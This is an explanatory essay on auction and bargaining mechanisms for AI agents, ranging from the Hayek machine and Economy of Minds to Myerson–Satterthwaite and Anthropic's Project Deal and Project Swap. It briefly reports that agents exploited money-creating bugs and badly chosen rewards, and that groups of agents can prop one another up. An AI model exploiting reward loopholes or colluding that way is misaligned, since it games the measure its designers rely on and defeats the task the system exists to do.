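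The agents are small programs, each with its own wealth. In each auction, every agent simulates its actions and estimates how valuable the resulting state would be. It bids that estimate, or all its wealth if it has less. The highest bidder pays the current owner, carries out its actions, and keeps any reward plus whatever the next owner pays. An agent that becomes rich enough creates mutated copies of itself, gives them starting capital, and takes a share of their profits. An agent whose wealth falls below its starting capital disappears.

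The design follows three principles that Baum and Durdanovic trace partly to Miller and Drexler: everything has an owner, all trades are voluntary, and trades neither create nor destroy money. An owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. If every agent makes only profitable trades, a newcomer can make money only by increasing what the whole system earns from outside. The agents start as random code and are far from rational, but those that trade at a loss run out of money.

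In the main test, a puzzle called Blocks World, the program has to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks between three other stacks. It receives a reward only when the copy is complete. In its best run, the Hayek machine solved almost 90% of problems with 200-block stacks, with hundreds of agents acting in sequence. The other learning methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried handled no more than about 8 blocks. Both results relied on a built-in function that counted correctly placed blocks. Without it, the Hayek machine handled about 50.

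Baum and Durdanovic also tried choosing each winner by a lottery weighted by the bids, instead of always taking the highest bidder, and the system never got past six blocks. When changes to the design or bugs in the code let agents create money, the agents exploited this and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. These failures are good evidence that the chains depended on the accounting, since the mutation and selection of programs continued as before. They also suggest that agents can exploit a loophole without understanding it, because selection favours any program that happens to profit from it.

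### A chain of three agents

Suppose a customer pays $1.00 for a checked report. The searcher buys from the platform the right to start the job, and each later agent buys the work from the agent before it. All three sales use the first-price rule, so each buyer pays its own bid.

| Agent | Pays for the work so far | Own cost | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | $0.30 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.10 |
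| Drafter | $0.50 | $0.20 | $0.80 | $0.10 |
| Checker | $0.80 | $0.10 | $1.00 | $0.10 |

The work costs $0.40 in total, so the chain creates a surplus of $0.60. The agents keep $0.30 of it and the platform collects the other $0.30. Each bid is higher than the one before. Baum and Durdanovic identify this as the condition for a stable chain, because an agent that regularly sells for less than it paid will go broke.

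The prices also carry information back along the chain. If a new searcher supplies notes so well organised that drafting costs only $0.10, the drafter can afford to pay $0.10 more for them. The searcher then has a reason to keep organising its notes, even if it knows nothing about drafting.

The checker would still profit if it paid $0.85 for the draft, but it would rather pay much less than $0.80. Suppose, though, that a second checker could do the same work at a cost of $0.20. It could afford to bid up to $0.80, so the first checker would have to offer at least that much to get the draft (strictly, a fraction of a cent more).

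If the rival leaves, the first checker can win with a bid of $0.01 and could earn $0.89. But the drafter would then spend $0.20 on a draft that sells for $0.01, losing $0.19 even if it gets the notes for free, so it stops drafting. The searcher loses its only buyer and stops too, since each search would cost it $0.10. The checker then has nothing to check, and the entire $0.60 surplus is lost.

The checker would have done better to pay more. The notes and the draft cost $0.30 to produce, so a price of $0.40 could keep the other agents in business and leave the checker with $0.50. But by the time a draft is for sale, the drafter has already spent the money, so a checker that considers only the current auction has no reason to pay more than the minimum. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and human firms deal with it by agreeing on prices in advance or by merging. Agents in a chain of separate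 auctions can do neither, so the chain needs competition at every step.

### Second-price auctions and the best sequence of agents

Neither Holland nor Baum proved that self-interested bidding in a chain leads to good decisions overall. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) proved it for second-price auctions. They model a task as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a sequence of decisions in which the current state contains everything relevant to what may happen next. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the optimal policy earns the highest total reward on average. Each agent can perform one kind of action, and the agents hold an auction in every state to decide which of them acts.

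The winner earns any immediate reward, plus the highest bid in the next auction, minus the second-highest bid in its own. Chang and colleagues prove that it is then an equilibrium for every agent to bid its Q-value, which is the total reward expected if that agent acts now and the best agents act afterwards. If all agents bid this way, the highest bidder in each state is the agent that should act, so the auctions carry out the optimal policy.

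The checker, at the end of the chain, will receive $1.00 and spend $0.10, so a draft is worth $0.90 to it. Under the second-price rule, it can do no better than bid that amount. The drafter will receive $0.90 and spend $0.20, so it bids $0.70 for the notes. The searcher will receive $0.70 and spend $0.10, so it bids $0.60 for the job, which is the surplus of the whole chain. If a generalist agent could do the entire job alone at a cost of $0.50, it would value the job at the remaining $0.50. The searcher would outbid it, so the cheaper plan would win without any agent comparing the two plans.

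This result is weaker than the one for a single auction, where truthful bidding is best whatever the rivals do. In a chain, an agent's valuation depends on what later agents will bid, and there can be bad equilibria. In an example from Chang and colleagues, two agents value a state at 1 and 2 but bid 100 and 0. The agent that values the state less wins and pays the other's bid of 0. The other would have to pay 100 to displace it, so neither gains by changing its bid.

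Like the proof for single auctions, this one assumes that agents are myopic, caring only about the current transaction. This makes training easier, because an agent doesn't have to learn the long-term consequences of its bids. The assumption also excludes agents that bid low now to drive down prices later, or overpay a supplier to keep it in business.

Another problem is that the seller receives the highest bid while the buyer pays only the second-highest. An agent can therefore bid far more than the work is worth without paying more, which inflates the apparent value of all the earlier steps. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. To fix it, they put at least two exact copies of every agent into the market. Identical agents make identical bids, so the two highest bids are equal and the seller receives what the buyer pays.

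They tested this in a simple environment with six states in a row and a reward of 0.8 at the far end. Agents competed to move the system left or right. Without copies, the agents failed to find the best route under any of the payment rules. Under the first-price rule, bids fell to almost zero because each agent paid as little as it could, like the checker without a rival. When the seller received the highest bid but the buyer paid the second-highest, the agent that moved the system the wrong way outbid the one that moved it the right way. The system learned fastest when agents had copies and the seller received only what the buyer paid.

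Copies solve the bidding problem by eliminating profit. Two identical checkers each bid $0.90 for the draft. The winner pays $0.90, spends $0.10 and receives $1.00, so it makes no profit. The same happens at every step, and the platform collects the whole $0.60. Gemp and colleagues argue that nobody would enter an agent in such a market, because taking part carries risks and earns nothing on average. An owner would also have no reason to copy its own agent, since competition from the copy would eliminate its profit, and would try to stop others from copying the agent. These objections are much weaker for an internal market, where one operator can copy agents freely and doesn't need to reward them for taking part.

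In a market between owners, agents need to make a profit, but their profits can distort the choice of plan. In the first-price chain, the searcher values the job at $0.40, because the drafter and the checker each keep $0.10. The generalist values it at $0.50, so it can now outbid the searcher, and the surplus falls from $0.60 to $0.50. Margins add up along a chain, which gives an advantage to agents that do more of the work themselves. The limits on losses from bid shading in the previous section apply to single auctions, so they do not rule out this loss.

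### Three payment rules and the single buyer

Gemp and colleagues studied markets in which each agent has similar but not identical rivals, a case between the two extremes. They compared the first-price rule with two versions of the second-price rule. In the plain version, the seller receives the highest bid, and the platform pays the difference between the highest and second-highest bids. In the credit-conserving version, the seller receives only the second-highest bid. The table applies the three rules to the sale of the draft, which is worth $0.90 to the checker and $0.80 to its rival.

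| Rule | Checker pays, with a rival | Drafter receives, with a rival | Checker pays, without a rival | Drafter receives, without a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Second-price | $0.80 | $0.90 | $0.00 | $0.90 |
| Credit-conserving second-price | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.00 | $0.00 |

The rules give similar results when there is a rival. Without one, the drafter can survive only under the plain second-price rule, and only because the platform contributes $0.90. A platform that did this regularly would lose money.

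Gemp and colleagues confirmed this in a simulated translation market. Each agent could translate from one language into another at a known cost, and a translation into the right target language earned $1. The agents had to discover that translating French into English through Spanish cost $0.02, while translating directly cost $0.50. With one agent for each pair of languages, some texts had only one possible buyer. Under the first-price and credit-conserving rules, these buyers paid almost nothing, and the agents who sold to them went bankrupt. Each bankruptcy removed a bidder from an earlier auction, which left more texts with a single buyer, until the market failed. The plain second-price rule kept the market going, but the platform had to add as much as $0.88 to a single sale.

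The market recovered when each pair of languages had two agents whose costs differed somewhat, but only with some methods of learning to bid. Thompson sampling failed because each agent guessed the lowest winning bid and then bid at random around its guess. Even an agent with a perfect guess lost half its auctions, which was frequently enough to break the chain. With four agents for each pair of languages, every method worked. A market therefore needs at least one serious rival at every step, and may need more while agents are still learning.

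### Results with language models

In their experiments with language models, Gemp and colleagues used the models to do the work and gave each agent a small neural network to set its bids. The language models stayed fixed, while each network learned what a state was worth to its agent and what fraction of that value to bid. This design avoids the problem that Fradkin and Krishnan identified, because no agent has to state its own chance of success.

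In the News Market, agents answer questions about 1,000 corporate and scientific controversies, which are invented so that no model can know the answers from its training. The documents are in four archives, including medical journals and social media. Two agents compete to search each archive, one with narrow queries and the other with broad ones, and a sales agent combines the findings into an answer. HotpotQA is an existing test in which each answer depends on two of ten paragraphs. For this test, each of ten agents can read one paragraph, and three others compete to write the answer.

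All agents in these two markets used Gemini-3.5-flash-lite, a small and cheap model. The markets were compared with a single agent that could search or read everything itself, running on either the same model or the larger Gemini-3.1-pro-preview. Mirror descent and PPO are two ways of learning how to bid. Costs are in US cents per task.

| System | News Market, success | News Market, cost | HotpotQA, success | HotpotQA, cost |
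|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, small model | 48.4% | 0.035 | 84.8% | 0.042 |
| Single agent, larger model | 78.8% | 1.060 | 91.2% | 1.677 |
| Market, mirror descent | 73.4% | 0.102 | 85.0% | 0.344 |
| Market, PPO | 40.0% | 0.053 | 58.0% | 0.292 |

On the News Market, the better market closed most of the gap between the small model and the larger one, at about a tenth of the larger model's cost. The agents in that market also made a profit. On HotpotQA, the market did no better than a single agent on the same model and cost eight times as much. A chain of specialists probably helps more when the information is in separate places and each search has to build on the last.

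The learning method mattered as much as whether a market or a single agent did the work. Under mirror descent, an agent bids a slightly smaller fraction of its valuation after a win and a slightly larger one after a loss. PPO, a widely used method for training AI systems by reward, compares each profit with the agent's recent average. As competition reduced everyone's margins, even successful bids earned less than that average, so agents learned to bid too little. With PPO, the market did worse than one agent working alone.

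PPO did work in a third test, on competition problems from Omni-MATH. Agents bid to write, check or improve a solution, while another agent bid to submit the current answer and end the process. The market therefore bought another improvement only when some agent valued it more than submitting. The market solved 74.8% of the problems, with an average of 0.28 improvements each. A central controller that decided when to stop solved 72.6%, with an average of 0.24. Two compulsory improvements solved 71.8%, and a single attempt solved 69.2%. The market's gain over the central controller is small but statistically significant. This comparison is the most relevant one for choosing between a market and an orchestrator, because both could use similar agents in a similar sequence.

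All three of these markets relied on a central assessor, a language model that examined the work so far and produced scores for the bidding networks to use. On the News Market and HotpotQA, it scored each agent from 0 to 10 for how useful it would be next. Its News Market instructions specified the correct order of work. It had to give the sales agent a 0 or 1 while important facts were missing, and high scores to the agents that could find them. The assessor accounted for nearly half the market's cost on the News Market and over 90% on HotpotQA.

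Much of the planning therefore took place outside the market. The obvious control experiment would give each step to the highest-scoring agent without an auction. For these two tests, Gemp and colleagues instead compared the market with single agents that had no assessor and no training on earlier tasks. The News Market result is good evidence that the whole system works, but we can't tell from it how much the bidding contributed. The assessor would also be a problem in a market between owners, because every owner would have to trust whoever ran the assessor.

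These chains also limit work to one agent at a time, because each buyer takes over the whole task. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) propose splitting the state of a task into separate goods that different agents can own and improve in parallel. The market would then have to price many goods at once, including goods that are useful only in combination, and finding such prices is often computationally intractable.

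### Economy of Minds

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) revives Baum's approach but uses evolution instead of learned bidding. All the agents in a group use the same unchanging language model but have different written instructions. One part of the instructions describes when the agent should offer to act, and another describes what it should do. Each agent also has a fixed bid and a balance of virtual money. At each step, the agents that consider themselves suited to the situation enter an auction, and the highest bidder acts.

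The payments follow the bucket brigade. If agent *a* wins with a bid of *b*, its wealth *W* changes as follows:

*W* → *W* − *b* + reward + the next winner's bid

The first winner pays its bid to the house, and every later winner pays the agent that acted before it. Each agent also pays rent from time to time, so an agent that never does anything useful eventually runs out of money. Bankrupt agents leave the population. A language model then writes new agents in two ways, which Qi and colleagues call exploitation and exploration. Exploitation makes small changes to a rich agent's instructions, and exploration rewrites a failed agent's instructions to correct its mistakes.

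A newcomer bids a small increment above the best competing bid in the first auction it enters, so it gets to act at least once. Its bid never changes after that. An agent that bids more than its work is worth loses money and goes bankrupt, while one that bids less grows rich and produces offspring that enter with slightly higher bids. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid in a recurring situation ends up within one increment of what the best available agent can earn there. The proof assumes that good new agents keep appearing and that the payoffs in each situation stay stable. The second assumption is demanding because an agent's payoff includes the next agent's bid, and the next agent may be replaced at any time.

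The headline result comes from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The agents used Llama-3.1-8B, a small and old model, and could write only short outputs. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from the Harvard institute where some of the researchers work, reports that accuracy rose from 15.9% to 57%, compared with 51.9% for a single unrestricted agent on the same model. But 57% was the best run, and the mean was 43.9%, 8 points below the single agent. Training improved the group a great deal, but picking the best run by its test score overstates how well the method works.

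The averages were more favourable in other tests. On a task about reducing the cost of moving data between cloud computing centres, Economy of Minds reached an average cost of 673 over three attempts, compared with 930 for an evolutionary coding program that ran for ten times as many rounds. On a test of open-ended scientific research, its accuracy averaged 8.5%, with a best run of 20.0%, while another self-improving system on the same model averaged 1.8%. John reports that the team still plans to compare groups of agents with single models on equal computing budgets.

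### Auctions and selection

Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. They ran these tests on a financial research benchmark, where each agent could use only one of four tools, while the single agent used for comparison could use all four.

| Version | Mean accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
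| Without exploitation (changing rich agents) | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without exploration (rewriting failed agents) | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| Single agent | 45.0% | 45.0% |

Removing the auction lowered the mean score by 4.5 percentage points, which is less than one question per run on the 20-question test. Removing exploration lowered it by more than five questions, to well below the single agent's score. The advantage seems to come mostly from writing new agents and keeping the good ones, and much less from the auction that decides which agent acts. Results on the cloud task support this. A group of agents that did not evolve tried the task repeatedly and reached a cost of 999 at best, which was worse than the evolutionary coding program's result.

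In the scientific research test, the agent that carried out derivations started with four general instructions. After five generations of selection, its descendants had eight specific checks, such as whether there were enough equations to determine the unknowns. They checked more of their own work, so the group relied less on a separate verifier. Descendants of the original agent took part in nine of the eleven successful training episodes. An orchestrator could perhaps have gained the same benefit without any payments, by revising its agents' instructions after each failure.

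Payments may still be useful for tracking how well each agent does. Wealth determines which agents survive and which the system copies, and the bucket brigade lets an agent early in the chain earn wealth even though the reward arrives at the end. But the market stops operating after training. Qi and colleagues switch off payments, rent and bankruptcy for the final tests and leave the bids fixed, so the "auction" is just a priority list that puts the highest-ranked willing agent in charge.

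The agents never bid strategically. None can lower its bid when a rival disappears or raise it to keep a competitor out. Qi and colleagues tried letting the language model choose the bids and making bids proportional to wealth, but fixed bids worked best. Gemp and colleagues treat this as the main difference between the two systems, since agents in Economy of Minds can go bankrupt but cannot adjust their behaviour to earn more. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh similarly describe the agents in the Hayek machine and its successors as programs, not as maximisers of their own utility.

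Fixed bids give some protection against the collapse caused by a single buyer, because an established checker would keep paying $0.80 after its rival left. But a newcomer that faces no competitor in its first auction is given a fixed bid close to zero, so it pays its suppliers almost nothing until a rival enters. Fixed bids are also practical only in an internal market, where the operator can impose them. In a market between owners, the checker's owner could instruct it to bid $0.01.

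Even agents that cannot choose their bids may come to exploit a badly chosen reward, because selection by wealth favours whatever the reward measures. Bankruptcy only partly protects against groups of such agents. Qi and colleagues show that a lone agent that persistently overbids will go broke, but a group of agents that support one another can survive as long as the group takes in more money from outside than it pays out.

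## Bargaining between agents that represent different people

A chain of agents can collapse when one step has only one buyer. In trade between people, one buyer often faces one seller. Someone who offers a used bicycle to a neighbour, for example, has no rival bids to help set the price, so the two of them, or their AI agents, have to negotiate it.

Suppose the seller would accept no less than $30 and the buyer would pay no more than $60. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the surplus is $30. But neither knows the other's limit, and each has a reason to hide its own. A buyer who admits to a limit of $60 may be asked for $59. If both sides claim tighter limits than they have, they may miss a deal that would have helped them both.

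### Splitting the difference

The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple game that shows how much this can cost. Buyer and seller each name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise they don't trade. The buyer's valuation, *v*, is the most it would pay, and the seller's cost, *c*, is the least it would accept, both in units of $100. Each side knows its own number and believes the other's is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

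In the equilibrium they found, the seller asks for (2/3)*c* + 1/4 and the buyer offers (2/3)*v* + 1/12. The seller's rule is its best response to the buyer's. If the seller raises its ask *s* by a cent, it gains half a cent on every sale that still goes through, because the price is the midpoint of the ask and the offer. But it loses the sales to buyers whose offers only just matched its ask, each of which was worth *s* − *c*. The buyer's offer is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1/12 and 3/4, so the gain and loss balance when *s* − *c* = (3/4 − *s*)/2. Solving for *s* gives the seller's rule, and the same reasoning gives the buyer's.

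The buyer's offer meets the seller's ask only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. In the bicycle example, the seller asks for $45, the buyer offers $48.33, and they trade at $46.67. If the buyer's limit were $50, the buyer would offer $41.67, and they would not trade even though a trade would produce a surplus of $20.

A gap of size *d* between valuation and cost has probability density 1 − *d*. If the two sides traded whenever *v* exceeded *c*, the average surplus would be the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. In the game they trade only when the gap is at least 1/4, so the integral starts there and gives 9/64, about 84% of the possible gains. Only 56% of the worthwhile deals happen, but the missed deals are those with the smallest gains.

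### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Better rules would not recover the missing 16%. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in this example no voluntary, unsubsidised bargaining procedure has an equilibrium with a higher average surplus. Their general result is that no procedure can have all four of these properties:

- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise.
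- Each side does best by reporting its valuation honestly, if the other side does too.
- Neither side, once it knows its own valuation, expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts in money.

The theorem concerns a single indivisible object and traders who care only about their average gain. Each knows its own valuation, which carries no information about the other's. Each valuation could lie anywhere within some range, and the two ranges overlap. The proof depends on this spread of possible valuations. For example, without it, if the seller valued the object at either $1 or $4 and the buyer valued it at either $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 would achieve everything on the list.

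The theorem also covers haggling, even though people who haggle don't report their valuations. A program could ask for your valuation and then haggle exactly as you would have. If your haggling strategy was already the best one for you, you couldn't gain by lying to the program, because a lie would only make it haggle differently. Economists call this equivalence between haggling and honest reporting the revelation principle. An AI agent that bargains for someone works much like this program.

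The difficulty is that the payments need a subsidy. One way to encourage honest reports is to let a trader's report affect only whether it trades, as in a second-price auction. The buyer then pays the lowest valuation at which it would still have got the bicycle, which is the seller's $30. The seller receives the highest cost at which it would still have sold, which is the buyer's $60. Each gains the full $30 that the trade creates, so someone else has to supply another $30. Averaged over all possible pairs, the subsidy is 1/6, which equals the average gain that trade could create. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other scheme can get honest reports and the same trades with a smaller subsidy.

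A profit-seeking broker would take money out instead. If the two sides must trade through the broker, it earns the most by letting them trade only when the gap is at least 1/2. The table compares the possibilities in the uniform case.

| Rule | Trade happens when | Share of worthwhile deals | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised honest reporting | *v* exceeds *c* | 100% | 100% |
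| Splitting the difference | *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4 | 56% | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | *c* is below 1/2 and *v* above it | 50% | 75% |
| Profit-seeking broker | *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/2 | 25% | 50% |

The broker also keeps half of the small surplus that remains. A fixed price does surprisingly well, and neither side can gain by lying about whether it accepts. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that a fixed price loses at most half the possible gains whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median valuation. But *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) found that truthful trade is again impossible when the parties trade several units or several kinds of goods, even if each price is set in advance.

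### Which obstacles agents could remove

The theorem already assumes that bargaining takes no time, effort or money and that both sides play as well as they can, so AI agents cannot avoid its result by bargaining faster or more cleverly. They can help only by changing one of its conditions.

If both agents stated their principals' true limits, splitting the difference would capture the whole surplus, but each principal could then gain by switching to a less honest agent. A seller with a cost of $30 who faces an honest buyer maximizes its average profit by asking for $53.33. This raises the profit from $12.25 to $16.33 but lowers the average surplus from $24.50 to $21.78. An honest agent also doesn't help if its own principal lies to it. Developers can make agents honest, but in a market between owners their honesty may not last unless each side can check both the other's agent and the instructions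 it received.

An agent might also estimate what a bicycle is worth to its principal without asking, by reading that person's messages and past purchases. A mediator whom both sides trust could then compare the two agents' estimates. Misleading the mediator would then take more than stating a false number. This seems more promising than relying on honesty, but it requires people to hand over the information that a counterparty would most like to have.

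The right to refuse a trade is harder to give up. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention an earlier mechanism, by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, that achieves efficient trade without a subsidy but leaves some people expecting to lose once they know their own valuations. Someone selling a single bicycle would decline to take part if they expected to lose. An agent that makes thousands of small trades could accept if its principal gains over the whole series, but it would need a binding commitment not to skip the trades it expects to lose on. In an internal market, the operator can impose this commitment or pay the subsidy in virtual money.

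The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* notes that the result depends on how the two sides' information is related and can fail when they trade continuous quantities. Agents that buy computing by the second may therefore face a milder problem than agents that buy whole items such as bicycles. Competition among many buyers and sellers also reduces the loss. Similarly, Aldridge (2026) writes that "Impossibility results persist; only their cost moves" in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a review of trading technology from floor traders to AI agents.

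### When agents know each other's valuations

Removing secrecy between agents makes fully efficient trade possible, but real agents may still not achieve it. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten language models. Copies of the same model traded with each other, each instructed to maximise its own gains, and the experiments varied what each agent knew about the other side.

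In one experiment, two agents with different stocks of two goods could swap any amounts. Both always knew each other's stocks. Under "coarse" information, each agent also knew which good the other preferred, and under "full" information it knew exactly how much each good was worth to the other. Each model played 90 markets per condition.

| Model | Share of possible gains, coarse information | Share of possible gains, full information |
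|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

In these four cases, full information helped the models that had been trading badly and hurt those that had been trading well. Erdogan and colleagues distinguish discovering value (finding the trade that creates the most) from capturing it. Exact figures help agents do both. With several models, agents that had the figures made more counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the total. An agent might ask for two units in return for one when a two-for-two swap would have created more value.

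A second experiment had a buyer and a seller bargain over the price of one good. The total surplus was fixed, so Erdogan and colleagues scored how it was divided, using four times the product of the two sides' shares. An equal split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.36, and failure to agree scores 0. Under coarse information, the agents knew only whether a mutually beneficial price existed. In negotiations of up to six messages, GPT-6 Sol's average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when the agents learned the exact figures, but Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17.

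A platform that knows both sides' valuations may therefore get better results by telling the agents only that a deal is possible, or only which goods the other side prefers. How much it should tell them depends on which models the agents use, and the platform doesn't choose the models in a market where agents represent different owners.

### Cheaper search, negotiation and contracting

The theorem leaves out the effort of bargaining, which may be the larger loss for small trades. Suppose a sale would create a surplus of $6, but finding a partner and agreeing on terms takes each person ten minutes, which they value at $20 an hour. Together they would spend time worth $6.67, so the sale doesn't happen. If two agents can arrange it for ten cents each, the sale leaves a net surplus of $5.80.

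Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues make this argument for the economy as a whole in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a title that refers to Coase's account of why firms exist. Much of the cost of using markets is human labour, such as learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to do this work at very low cost, and to take on searches and negotiations that nobody would have bothered with. An agent can also bargain with many counterparties at once and start months early, because it has no other work competing for its time.

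If agents reduce the effort of taking part in a market, better market rules would also become practical. Some matching procedures with excellent theoretical properties require everyone to rank all their options, which is too tedious for most people. An agent could produce the ranking from a conversation with the person it represents, if it understands them well enough.

Shahidi and colleagues also expect new frictions:

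- **Congestion.** When a tailored job application costs almost nothing, employers receive far too many of them. Each applicant's agent acts sensibly, and the cost falls on everyone who has to read the results. Charging a small fee per application or message would make senders bear some of it.
- **Obfuscation.** Firms that can no longer exploit inattentive customers may make their prices harder to compare.
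- **Preferences.** People cannot spell out everything they want, and agents misinterpret some of what they do say. The problem is small for someone selling a house, who mostly cares about price and speed, and much larger for someone buying one.
- **Ownership.** A platform may lend customers an agent, as a bowling alley lends shoes. Such an agent can be well integrated with the platform, but it may steer people towards whatever suits the platform. Customers who bring their own agents may find that the platform restricts them.

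The last of these could cancel much of the benefit. A platform that supplies the agents on both sides and controls the only channel between them is in the same position as Myerson and Satterthwaite's broker, which makes the most money by blocking three quarters of the worthwhile deals.

Shahidi and colleagues point out that even if agents make markets more efficient, this does not determine who gets the gains. A seller that learns the most each customer would pay can sell to more people and still leave them with almost none of the gains. They treat the overall effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

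### Project Deal

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models trade real belongings on behalf of 69 employees in San Francisco, each with a budget of $100 (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted listings and haggled in ordinary language on Slack, a workplace messaging service. They could not consult the employees once trading had begun.

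The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. People then met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. The man who received the snowboard already owned the same model. His agent had chosen something that suited his taste, but it lacked information about what he owned.

Anthropic ran three other markets in parallel, with the same people and items, and didn't tell participants which of the four was real. In the real market and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Opus. Because the models were assigned at random, the comparison between them isn't biased by some people owning better things or giving better instructions.

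The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
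| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The average price was $20.05, so each price effect is about an eighth of that. Some individual differences were much larger. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The estimates may be somewhat too high, since they include only completed sales and Opus may have been better at finding keen buyers.

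Participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 what Haiku got them, a split that could easily arise by chance. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off.

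That conclusion is plausible, but the survey is small, and people may not have noticed the disadvantage because a couple of dollars matters less to most of them than whether they like what they bought. Ordinary customers might be even less likely to notice, though, because they would see the result of only one market, while these participants could compare all four.

The instructions people gave their agents mattered less than which model the agents used. Some people asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, and others told them to bargain hard and start with very low offers. Hard bargaining had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on the price a buyer paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. With only 69 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

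The volunteers were colleagues who would meet again, were spending money Anthropic had given them, and had little reason to cheat. They had also chosen to take part and worked for the company that built the agents. Their enthusiasm (46% said they would pay for such a service) is therefore weak evidence about the general public, and the smooth trading may not carry over to strangers or to companies with more at stake. The random assignment of models is more informative because it shows that a gap between models can change prices even in a friendly market. The size of this effect probably depends on the models used, and Anthropic has since replaced both.

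### Who gains from a better agent

The price differences in Project Deal affect how the buyer and seller divide the surplus, not its size. If the folding bike was worth $30 to its seller and $80 to its buyer, the sale created a surplus of $50 whichever model handled it. The seller would have gained $8 and the buyer $42 at a price of $38, compared with $35 and $15 at a price of $65. The extra deals that stronger agents made are better evidence that they create value, but some may have replaced sales that other people's agents would have made.

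Anthropic's two price estimates also imply that the price advantage of a stronger model nearly disappears when both sides use one. If the seller switches from Haiku to Opus, the price rises by $2.68, and if the buyer switches as well, it falls by $2.45, for a net increase of 23 cents.

This could lead to wasteful competition. Suppose the better model costs an extra $1 per deal. Either side gains about $1.50 by upgrading alone, and loses about as much by being the only one who doesn't upgrade. So both upgrade, the price hardly changes, and each is roughly $1 worse off than if neither had. The extra spending is worthwhile for society only if better agents also find better trades.

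People who cannot afford a better agent would do worst. Shahidi and colleagues think competition will make basic agents cheap or free, because software is easy to copy. But if agents bargain better with more computing power, the price of a good one could rise with the stakes of the deal. The researchers expect extra computing power to bring diminishing returns eventually, which would limit the gap between basic and expensive agents.

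### Project Swap

An agent can also bargain well for the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel published in September, was designed to measure this. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched books and haggled on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy.

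Each participant also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared this ranking with the one the participant's agent had inferred from the conversation. Agents put pairs of books in the same order as their principals 61% of the time, which Anthropic calls surprisingly good for such a short chat. Random guessing would achieve 50%, or about five fewer of the 45 possible pairs.

The agents traded well given what they knew, and the market fell short of its potential mostly because they lacked information about their principals. This is a different problem from the one in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which assumes that each trader knows its own valuation. Missing information can also do more damage than poor haggling over a sale that goes through, which only moves money from one person to another. For example, if an agent believes a book is worth $15 to its principal when it is really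 worth $5, and buys it for $12 from someone who valued it at $10, the trade destroys $5 of value even though both agents report a success.

A longer interview with the principal may help more than a stronger negotiating agent. An agent could also check with its principal before closing a deal, though neither experiment relied on this during trading. Checking uses some of the time that agents are meant to save, so it makes most sense for expensive purchases.

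The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But agents told to be tough and ruthless did slightly better, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Financial Times reporting. This doesn't necessarily contradict Project Deal, since dozens of reruns can reveal effects too small to show up in four markets.

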